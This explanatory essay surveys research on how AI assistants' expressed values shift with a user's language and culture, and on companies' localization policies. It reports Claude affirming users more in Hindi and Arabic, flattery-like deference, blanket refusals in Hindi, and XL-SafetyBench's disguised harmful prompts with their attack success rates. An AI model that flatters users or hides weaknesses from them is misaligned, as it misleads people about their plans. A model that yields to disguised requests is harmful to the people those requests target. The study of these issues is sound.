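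The researchers looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced them to four axes. An encouraging reply, for example, is also likely to be positive and less likely to stress accuracy. A conversation's position on an axis depends on which group of values Claude expressed more.

| Axis | What the two ends mean | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|---|
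| Deference–caution | Accommodating the user, or guarding against risk | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–rigour | Encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Explaining in depth, or doing only what was asked | English | Arabic |
| Candour–execution | Being open about uncertainty, or giving a polished answer | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth–rigour and candour–execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour, and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and might come away with different impressions of how good it is.

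Hindi speakers might also ask Claude for different things, so the researchers controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. The four axes account for about 15% of the remaining variation, so a language's position on them only partly describes how Claude behaves in that language.

Anthropic's comparison of the three models gives a sense of scale. On the deference–caution axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. A person would struggle to notice this gap in a single conversation, but it could add up over many. The gap between two languages could be larger or smaller.

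Controlling for users' values also removes some adaptation from the comparison. If Hindi speakers mention family duty more often, Claude might reasonably respond by giving it more attention, but the comparison would exclude much of that response. The remaining difference is associated with the language itself, after allowing for what people asked and what they said they cared about.

### Moral judgements in different languages

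The four axes mostly describe how Claude treats the user, but a change of language can also affect moral judgements. When asked to score topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generally gave lower scores in Arabic to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were steadier across the four languages tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave most topics similar scores but refused all 20 times in Hindi. A single score for both importance and positivity is hard to interpret, since someone may think religion is very important to society without thinking it is a good influence.

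Some questions seem much more sensitive to language than others. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) asked whether a multilingual model behaves like one person who speaks several languages or like several people who each speak one. They gave more than 30 models human-translated survey questions in eight European languages, and varied details such as the order of the answers. Larger models trained as assistants were more consistent overall. On some questions, all the models agreed in every language, while on others their answers were split. Every assistant model that was otherwise consistent gave language-specific answers, but only to certain questions, so neither description fits a whole model.

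When answers do change with the language, they don't necessarily move towards the views of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, whether 13 actions were justifiable. They used a survey's wording in each country's languages, asked each question ten times, and compared the average answers with human ones. The model's answers varied considerably between languages but were closest to human answers in English-speaking and Western European countries.

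The pattern also depended on the type of action:

- On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar offences, the model condemned the act almost everywhere, more strongly than most populations did.
- On personal matters such as divorce, abortion and casual sex, its answers varied much less than people's and stayed close to Western levels.
- On political violence, people in most countries are strongly opposed, but the model's answers were more accepting and varied more from one country to another.

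The paper contradicts itself on personal matters outside the West. It describes the model as stricter than local people, but also as close to Western levels of acceptance, which are higher. The second description implies that the model was usually more permissive than local people.

Language is also a crude way to identify a country. The survey used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and Morocco, so this method gives all four essentially the same model answers, even if their populations' views differ. An earlier study, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), avoided the problem by choosing languages spoken mainly in one of the surveyed countries, such as Indonesian, Urdu and Shona. An assistant talking to a user in Arabic can't tell which country the user is from by the language alone.

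Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *Selon cette nouvelle étude, les chatbots IA changent de "personnalité"*, reported that Chinese researchers had tested five models and found them more open-minded when addressed in Mandarin. This suggests that switching language doesn't simply bring a model closer to the more traditional views often associated with non-Western countries. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese.

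### Language compared with an explicit instruction

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared the effect of language with that of telling a model to answer as a member of a country. They put 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models and scored how closely the models' answers matched each population's. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the measure is based on the Wasserstein distance. These are the results for China and Germany:

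| Prompt | GPT-5, China | GPT-5, Germany | Average of eight models, China | Average of eight models, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, as a member of the country | 0.895 | 0.913 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, as a member of the country | 0.898 | 0.913 | 0.859 | 0.877 |

On average, changing the language helped about as much as the instruction did, and combining them helped more. But GPT-5, the newest of the eight models, responded much more to the instruction than to the language. Switching to German didn't bring it closer to German opinion, and once it had been told which country to answer for, the language made almost no difference. The paper's summary recommends language as the more effective method, but that doesn't hold for GPT-5 on these two countries.

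The method may also measure knowledge more than values. Each model wrote a percentage for every option instead of choosing one. A model asked in Chinese to divide 100% among four answers might reasonably treat the task as a request to estimate Chinese opinion.

### Why the two sets of results can both be right

The studies measured different things. Pourdavood scored moral positions on subjects chosen because countries disagree about them. Anthropic's axes come from all the values Claude expresses in subjective conversations, and Huang and colleagues found that practical and epistemic values, such as helpfulness and transparency, made up more than half of the values Claude expressed. So Claude could encourage a user more in Hindi and question her more in Russian, while telling her in both languages that women should have the same rights as men.

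The studies also differ in sample size. With about 15,000 conversations in each language, the random error in Anthropic's averages is around 0.01 standard deviations. In Pourdavood's study, with 55 dilemmas per country, it is around 0.13. The two scales aren't identical, but a shift of 0.1 would be obvious in the first study and could easily go unnoticed in the second. Pourdavood's results are good evidence against a large effect of mentioning a country, but they don't rule out a small one.

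The cues also differ in scope, since a country's name is one fact that the model can use or ignore, while the language affects every word it reads and writes. GPT-5's response to an explicit instruction suggests that a model may be able to shift its answers when told to represent a country, even if it doesn't do so for a user who merely lives there.

These explanations don't fully remove the conflict. Moral scores for some topics did fall in Arabic, and those scores are more like the positions that barely moved in Pourdavood's test. The models, topics and type of question all differed, so any of them could be responsible. A better experiment would vary both language and country. The woman with the job offer could write in English or Arabic and say she lives in Cairo or Stockholm, with the rest of her message unchanged. Repeating each of the four versions many times and scoring the recommendation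 separately from the tone would show which cue affected which part of the reply.

### Deliberate adaptation and side effects of training

An assistant's behaviour may change in a way that suits a user's culture only by accident. Anthropic writes that the values Claude expresses vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", and that it doesn't yet know which properties of the training data are responsible. It suggests several possibilities. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The kind of text available may also differ, with more professional writing in one language than in another. Or Claude may have picked up real differences in how people converse.

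Some older evidence supports the first possibility. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how three families of models represent seven human values internally in 16 languages, and linked differences between languages to unequal amounts of training text. If Claude's warmth in Hindi has the same cause, it is partly because Anthropic's later training worked less well in Hindi. More data could then make Hindi replies more rigorous, even if nobody intended that change.

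The third possibility would be easier to defend, since the same balance of candour and respect can call for blunter wording in one language than in another. The labels don't distinguish this from a real loss of candour. Someone who asks in Hindi about a weak business plan should still learn that it is likely to fail. A researcher could test whether they do by having native speakers read the feedback and estimate the plan's chances. If Hindi and Russian readers gave similar estimates, the feedback would differ only in manner. If the Hindi readers were more optimistic, Claude's warmth would have obscured information they needed.

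A deliberate shift in behaviour isn't always better than an accidental one, but a developer that chose it can explain it, test it and offer users a way to change it. Nobody can do that for a shift that nobody has noticed. A bilingual user may also not know that she would get a more cautious answer in English than in Arabic, and so have no reason to ask again in the other language.

### How far the tests can be trusted

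Survey questions produce numbers that researchers can compare with human answers, but the numbers partly depend on the format. Pourdavood asked Claude five times how justifiable divorce is, and it answered 10, 7, 7, 7 and 10. Its answer on prostitution was 5 with the instruction to pick an option and 7 without it. Most of its other answers didn't change, but researchers who ask each question once in one wording can't tell which answers would change. Labat and colleagues found the same unevenness across their much larger set of models.

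Liu and colleagues checked their results by shuffling the answer options and changing the examples in the prompt. The countries that a model matched best and worst were nearly the same each time, with correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. This supports the ranking of countries more than any particular answer, because individual answers can change in both directions while the average over 144 questions stays almost the same.

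Asking for a choice can also create a preference that wouldn't otherwise appear. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, and builds a ranking from thousands of choices. The method will rank two countries even if the model would treat users from both the same way. In Pourdavood's study, Claude refused 15% of the survey questions but none of the requests for advice. Without the instruction to choose an option, it often declined to say whether it believed in God or heaven, although it readily gave advice on dilemmas about religion.

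Requests for advice are closer to what users do than survey questions are, but the replies need interpreting, and both of the main studies used one of the Claude models they were studying to score them. Pourdavood had a person check 40 replies, and that person's scores closely matched the model's. However, Pourdavood notes that the checker and the model share a Western outlook, so both could misjudge how a reply would sound in Lagos. The model also never gave a score above 9 on a 10-point scale, so the scoring may be part of the reason if advice looks more moderate than Claude's survey answers.

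The main risk in a study comparing languages is that the labelling model may label equivalent expressions differently depending on the language. Hindi and Arabic have formal expressions that native speakers can take as ordinary courtesy but outsiders can mistake for warmth. Anthropic tested for this bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, according to The Decoder, but could not rule out some remaining bias. Translation is an imperfect check because a good translator adds or removes courtesies to suit the language. Ratings by native speakers would be better evidence.

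The finding that a stated country makes little difference rests on older models than the finding that language makes a difference, so it may not hold for the newest assistants. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini are several generations old, while Anthropic's study covers models in use in May 2026.

### What users want

None of these studies asked users which reply they would prefer. Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know what kinds of variation speakers of each language want, or how the existing differences affect them. It proposes interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, then relating the answers to the values Claude expresses.

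Research on what users want from cultural adaptation is scarce and inconclusive. In the CARESSES care-home trial, residents rated a robot with information about their culture about the same as one without it, but the trial was small and the robots mostly made conversation. The native speakers who rated answers for CARE judged whether the answers were culturally appropriate, not whether they would want such answers themselves. A Japanese rater may recognise a very deferential reply as correct and still prefer a more direct one.

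Agreement with a national survey doesn't measure these preferences either. Two women who share most of their country's values could give identical answers to the World Values Survey and still want different things from an assistant. One may want advice that questions those values, perhaps because she already knows what her relatives think. The other may want an assistant that takes them for granted, so that she doesn't have to defend them before getting help.

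A useful study would let people ask their own question in their own language, then show them two replies that differ in only one respect. One pair might give the same recommendation, once in a warmer tone and once in a more direct one. Another might keep the tone and change how much the advice defers to family. If a pair varied both, researchers couldn't tell whether people liked the tone or the values, which is the problem with overall preference scores. They would also need to ask again some weeks later, because people often enjoy hearing that their plan is good and may feel differently after acting on it.

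## Which values should stay fixed, and who decides

People disagree about whether an agent should only adjust its manner and learn a user's circumstances, or should sometimes let her culture change its moral verdict too. Political philosophers had a similar argument in the 1990s about how far a liberal state should accommodate its minorities' customs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now have to take a position because they write the rules for models that people use worldwide.

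### The case for letting verdicts vary

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues for wide adaptation in *Decolonial AI Alignment*. Colonial governments changed the beliefs and values of the people they ruled, and Varshney thinks companies repeat this when they train models on a single idea of right and wrong. He borrows the concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, duties that depend on a person's context, from Hindu thought. He wants open models that communities can adjust by drawing on moral traditions that developers now leave out.

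The number of users makes this worry more serious. A popular assistant that underrates duty to parents misleads millions of people, while a counsellor who makes the same mistake misleads a few dozen clients. If communities decided such questions for themselves, some would still be wrong, but not all in the same way.

Another argument is that advice can hurt people if it ignores the society they live in. If an agent tells the woman with the job offer to stand up to her relatives and the job then falls through, she may have nobody to take her in. That risk is a good reason to find out about her circumstances, but not to give family duty more weight in some countries than in others.

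Religious and family commitments come closer to justifying different weights. Someone observing a year of mourning doesn't want an adviser who treats it as a pointless burden. To help her, the agent has to give the mourning roughly the importance she gives it. But the agent is then deferring to her own commitment rather than to her culture, so her sister, who has given up the custom, should get different advice. The case for adapting to a culture as such therefore rests mostly on Varshney's objection, because it concerns who has the authority to set an agent's values.

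### The case for fixed values

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, allows marriage "only with the free and full consent of the intending spouses". If an agent upheld this rule in Sweden but dropped it wherever most people thought parents should decide, it would fail the women who most needed the rule.

Critics have long objected that such rights are Western. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned against a declaration based only on the values of Western Europe and America. Most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote on the declaration, and Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because of the article on marriage. But Shaista Ikramullah, a delegate from Pakistan, championed that article as a way to fight child marriage and forced marriage, so opposition to a right within a region doesn't show that the right is foreign to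 it.

The case for uniform honesty is that users need to be able to trust the agent. If an agent described a war differently to readers in two neighboring countries, neither group could rely on it or use it to find out what people on the other side believed. The wording can still vary between languages, as long as readers understand the facts the same way.

Some verdicts should also stay fixed for the practical reason that an agent can't check a user's culture. If its verdicts depended on the culture a user claimed, a man could get help controlling his wife by saying it was customary in his culture.

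These arguments support keeping a fairly short list of values fixed. Human rights don't determine whether the woman should take the job abroad, and an honest agent could advise her either way.

### Adapting within bounds

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed a way around the dispute in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* in 2020. He argues that designers don't have to discover the true morality. They need principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair. He considers three ways to find them:

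- look for principles that many traditions already support, each for its own reasons, with human rights as a leading candidate;
- ask what people would choose if they didn't know which position in the world they would occupy;
- combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

The method for deciding which values stay fixed can change the result. In a community where most people think parents should choose a daughter's husband, a vote might allow them to do so without her consent. People who didn't know whether they would be the father or the daughter would have a strong reason to require her consent.

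Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues described a more administrative scheme in a 2024 paper on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalising language models. Governments set restrictions that nobody else may lift, companies add rules for their own products, and users tailor whatever remains. This gives users a lot of freedom in ordinary matters. Its weak point is the role of governments, because some laws violate people's rights. For example, where the law forbids criticism of a ruler, restrictions meant to protect users prevent them from learning what the ruler has done.

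### Why disagreement doesn't settle the matter

Surveys show that moral beliefs differ between societies. Moral relativism is the further claim that each society's morality is correct for its own members. Disagreement doesn't prove this claim, since societies have also disagreed about what causes disease without all being right. A relativist can reply that scientists have agreed methods for settling such questions, whereas moral disputes can continue after everyone accepts the facts. That difference is real, but a moral dispute could also continue because one side is mistaken and hard to persuade.

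Even if relativism were true, outsiders wouldn't necessarily have to defer to a society's values. Bernard Williams pointed out in his 1972 book *Morality* that a popular version of relativism contradicts itself. It starts from the premise that "right" only means right for a particular society, and concludes that it is wrong for anyone to interfere with another society's values. But that "wrong" applies to everybody, which the premise rules out. By relativist standards, a company whose own society approved of promoting women's equality abroad would be right to promote it.

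Relativism also has the awkward consequence that reformers are wrong until most of their society agrees with them. An agent that took its verdicts from national opinion would have to tell a campaigner against child marriage that she was wrong, and then that she was right once public opinion changed.

A developer's defaults may still be wrong. People who live by a custom often know reasons for it that an outsider misses, so their support is evidence in its favour. That evidence is stronger if the people the custom burdens are free to object, and weaker if objecting would get them disowned. An agent that is unsure for this reason can ask questions or explain the disagreement. If it instead told an Egyptian woman that she must stay with her parents and a Danish woman in the same position that she may leave, it would be giving both a confident answer despite its uncertainty.

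### Whose version of the culture

Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) distinguishes two ways of respecting a culture. *External protections* shield a group from the decisions of the wider society, for example by guaranteeing schooling in its language or stopping outsiders from buying up its land. *Internal restrictions* let the group limit its members' freedom to question or abandon its traditions. Kymlicka thinks liberals should often support external protections but generally reject internal restrictions.

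Protecting a community from outsiders can also restrict its own members. If a community holds its land in common to keep outsiders from buying it, a member can't sell her share or borrow against it. Kymlicka treats this as a side effect of the protection and distinguishes it from rules meant to control her.

A dialogue agent can offer something like an external protection by working well in a minority language and describing local customs accurately, so that users don't have to adopt American assumptions to get help. It would impose an internal restriction if it hid a lawful option from a user because her elders disapproved of it.

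In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, first published in 1997, Susan Moller Okin argued that Kymlicka's test would miss many restrictions on women because they operate at home, where no formal rule records them. A group could respect its members' civil liberties in public while families decided whom daughters married. She also noted that the people who speak for a group are mostly older men, and that older women may help enforce the rules, so she wanted younger women to take part in any negotiation over a group's rights. Kymlicka replied that domestic oppression was a kind of internal restriction he opposed. They therefore disagreed less about the principle than about how to detect violations.

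The problem of minorities within minorities also applies to the data used for cultural adaptation. An agent trained on national averages, or on ratings from as few people as CARE used for Arab culture, could learn the father's account of the family's values and present it to the daughter as her own culture.

Okin's critics accused her of the opposite mistake. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that she judged minority women's traditions as an outsider and overlooked what the women said about them. An agent would repeat that mistake if it assumed that a woman who welcomed her parents' choice of husband must have been pressured to accept him.

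### A daughter who refuses a marriage

Suppose a 22-year-old writes that her parents have chosen a husband for her and expect her to accept him. She doesn't want to, and asks how to refuse.

If most people in her community think parents should decide, an agent that adopted the majority view might urge her to reconsider, taking her family's side against her request. Supporters of wide adaptation could object that her tradition probably contains arguments on her side too. Islamic jurists, for example, have long disagreed about how far a father may decide for an adult daughter. But the agent would already have to give her consent special importance to pick out the arguments that support it.

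An agent with fixed values would tell her that she is entitled to refuse. It could still harm her if it also kept its default manner and plan, and told her to announce her decision and move out. Her parents might respond by taking her phone and passport, or a brother might threaten her. She might also love her parents and want to stay on good terms with them.

The middle course seems best here. The agent would treat the need for her consent as fixed and adapt almost everything else. It could ask whether she feels safe, whether anyone else reads her messages, and which relative her father listens to. If she was safe, it could help her write a refusal that spares her parents embarrassment in front of the other family. If she wasn't, getting help would come first. In Britain she could contact the government's Forced Marriage Unit, but in some places the police might take her home.

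The same fixed value would allow different answers in other situations. If she liked the man and only wanted advice about meeting his family, the agent would have no reason to argue against the marriage. If her father wanted to explain why he thought it a good match, the agent could help him write to her. But it should refuse if he asked how to stop her from leaving the house.

### When deference becomes flattery

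The father and daughter share a culture, so an agent that followed that culture's morality would give them the same view of her duty. If it told him custom bound her and told her she was free, it would be following each user's wishes and using culture as an excuse.

Adaptation to a person can be hard to distinguish from flattery when the agent sees only one side. This was the case when Huang and colleagues found Claude mirroring users' values. The difference would be easier to see if an agent replied to relatives who want opposite things and those replies were compared. The replies could vary in tone and practical advice, but they should agree on the facts and on who may decide.

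Deference can also mislead a user about other people. Suppose the father asks whether his daughter will come to accept the marriage, and her messages make it clear that she won't. A polite agent might talk about the importance of patience and family harmony instead of telling him this, but he needs to hear it, however gently the agent puts it.

### What OpenAI allows localization to change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the company's policy on localization, or adjusting a product to a country's language, law and norms. Under this policy, localization may affect the language or tone of ChatGPT's replies, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it will state in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify any information it adds.

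This clearly allows changes in manner and rules out different facts for different audiences, but it is less clear about moral judgments. Two versions of ChatGPT could give the woman with the job offer the same facts about salaries and care homes, then recommend different choices. OpenAI also wants locally relevant AI to reflect "cultural norms and values", but doesn't explain how far that goes.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes defaults that context can change, such as tone, from defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, such as truthfulness and objectivity. Under this rule, ChatGPT could become more formal because a user wrote in Korean, but it shouldn't become less objective. If the user explicitly asked it to argue from a particular point of view, she would know that she had changed its stance.

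The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions at five levels, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that context can override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised that localization would never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government can therefore obtain a restriction by passing a law even if it couldn't obtain the same restriction by describing it as a cultural preference. OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions lets users know that something is missing without giving them the information.

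The exception for legal compliance appears to remain in force. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's limits. OpenAI published a much larger revision on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found that the "red-line principles", which included the exception, were unchanged.

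### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI's revision organises the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two additions to OpenAI's Model Spec that are relevant to culture: "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms, and there are new defaults on following social norms and supporting human agency. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, although it may take a side when someone asks it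 to.

In the daughter's case, these values conflict. Her family's expectation is a social norm, and refusing it is an exercise of her agency. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes suggests that the model may raise consequences a user has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. For example, it could ask the daughter whether she has thought about how her mother will react, but it shouldn't give her half-hearted help just because women in her position usually give in, or push her to break with her family because it expects her to be happier that way.

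Mowshowitz complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. This matters for culture because a general instruction to follow relevant norms doesn't specify whose norms are relevant.

OpenAI's staff make the final decisions about the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the result. The public can comment, and the company has sometimes changed the text in response. OpenAI wants models to follow instructions even when disobeying might seem to benefit society, because training them to judge when it would do so would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

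This is a sensible limit on the company's power, but it still involves moral decisions, such as treating a daughter's agency as a core value or letting context change a model's tone but not its objectivity. Even if these decisions are good, Varshney's question about who has the authority to make them remains.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, on the news site Semafor, that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 is an AI group chaired by the UAE president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and the result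 might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

The project was unfinished as of the February 2026 report, and the details were still under discussion. The UAE hoped for the political line, but the report doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to it. The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where Emirati law blocked an answer.

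Fluency in the dialect would serve the people who speak it, but the political line would serve the government, and a government's wishes are poor evidence of a people's culture. Emiratis don't choose their rulers in a national election, and roughly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners. Even if most citizens admired the monarchy, a chatbot that always agreed with it wouldn't represent the views of those who didn't. In Kymlicka's terms, the dialect resembles an external protection and the political line an internal restriction.

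OpenAI's promises about facts and disclosure offer limited protection here, because they cover products OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but doesn't require it. A version for a government's own staff may well count as one of these subscriptions. The bans on using models for manipulation, persecution or mass surveillance apply to every deployment, including those for governments. A loyal tone in an office tool might not break these bans, but using it to secretly shape public opinion probably would.

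OpenAI's other published example is much less troubling. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The government also partly decides what is in that curriculum, but Estonian students can see it, and voters can change who writes it.

### What Claude's constitution asks for

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on a ranking of instructions. Because Claude's behaviour affects people from many traditions, religions and worldviews, Anthropic wants Claude to be something they would all have good reason to welcome. Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of making the world more uniform. Where ethical traditions disagree, it asks Claude to emphasise the strands concerned with cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living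 together.

This is close to Gabriel's idea of principles that people could accept despite their differences, and it has the same difficulty. The father may not welcome an assistant that helps his daughter refuse a marriage. Anthropic can answer that he would have reason to accept it, since he too would want a say in his own marriage, but that means judging his objection by a standard he may reject. Anthropic doesn't avoid such judgements in the constitution, and states explicitly that pluralism doesn't mean pleasing everyone or refusing to take a position.

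Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political and moral subjects and withhold its own opinion. A company that deploys Claude can change some of these defaults. Honesty is much less flexible, and the constitution rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Many people in many cultures would consider that lie good manners, so Anthropic has clearly chosen one standard for everyone here.

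The standard covers only what Claude sincerely asserts, not everything it writes for others. Claude could help a user write a flattering letter to a Korean grandfather without violating the standard. If the user asked whether the letter was accurate, Claude would have to answer truthfully.

Pourdavood's finding that Claude's moral positions hardly changed when users named a country would fit these principles, although he tested an earlier model. His finding that Claude's survey answers were closest to those of Germans and the Dutch is more awkward for Anthropic, because a model can treat every tradition respectfully and still reflect one region's idea of what everyone has reason to accept.

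### Cultural sensitivity and resistance to misuse

One worry is that adaptation makes an agent easier to exploit. A model that has learned to respect local custom might be more willing to help the father lock his daughter in. If so, developers would have to choose between cultural sensitivity and safety.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both in ten countries, using one language for each. For misuse, they wrote 4,500 prompts that disguise a harmful request tied to a particular country. In a South Korean example, the user poses as a professor who needs data on fraud, but wants to forge property records to steal the large deposits that tenants there often pay instead of monthly rent. The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts that get an unsafe reply, including partial or indirect help.

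To test cultural sensitivity, they wrote 1,000 ordinary requests in which the user unknowingly plans something offensive or illegal. Someone organising an event in Türkiye might mention, among many other details, that the leftover bread will go in the bin, which people there consider disrespectful. The *cultural sensitivity rate* is the share of relevant replies that point out the problem. Two native speakers per country helped select the material, and GPT-5.2 scored the replies.

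| Model | Attack success (lower is safer) | Cultural sensitivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% |
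| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Across the ten models, the more sensitive ones tended to allow fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.74), the opposite of a trade-off. But this correlation depended heavily on the three models with public weights, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Among the other seven, it was −0.27 and not statistically significant. Choi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and resistance to attacks don't always go together and that developers should report them separately.

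The seven models are too few to show whether the two abilities are unrelated. The correlation of −0.27 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.61, and leaving out Grok alone changes it to about −0.57. Individual models provide clearer evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most culturally sensitive of the ten but still gave an unsafe reply to more than two-fifths of the attacks, while the two Claude models did well on both tests. Evidently, a developer can't assume that a model with one ability will have the other, but doesn't have to choose between them.

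Local development didn't guarantee cultural sensitivity. Most of the 27 models built for particular countries scored below 15%. Some also seemed safer than they were because their replies to attacks were irrelevant or incoherent. Attacks on the French model CroissantLLM succeeded only 8% of the time, but the model scored close to chance on a test of general ability.

The large models often had information about a custom but didn't apply it. They identified 83.2% of the problems when a short question raised them directly, but only 49.9% when the problem was a detail in a longer request. All ten did worse on the longer requests. Average sensitivity ranged from 69.5% for the United States to 37.7% for India, although Choi and colleagues can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

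These results compare different models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer made one model more accommodating. The cultural test also gives a model credit for warning about a custom and doesn't require it to endorse the custom. A model could tell the father how his neighbours would react to a broken engagement and still refuse to help him confine his daughter. The results give no reason to fear that kind of sensitivity, but they don't show whether changing a model's moral judgments would make it easier to misuse.

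The test covers laws as well as customs, including laws against blasphemy or insulting a monarch. A visitor who plans to post a joke about a king needs to know she could go to prison, and a model that warns her leaves the choice to her. If the model refused to discuss the king at all, it would be enforcing the law against her, whether or not the people living under the law support it.
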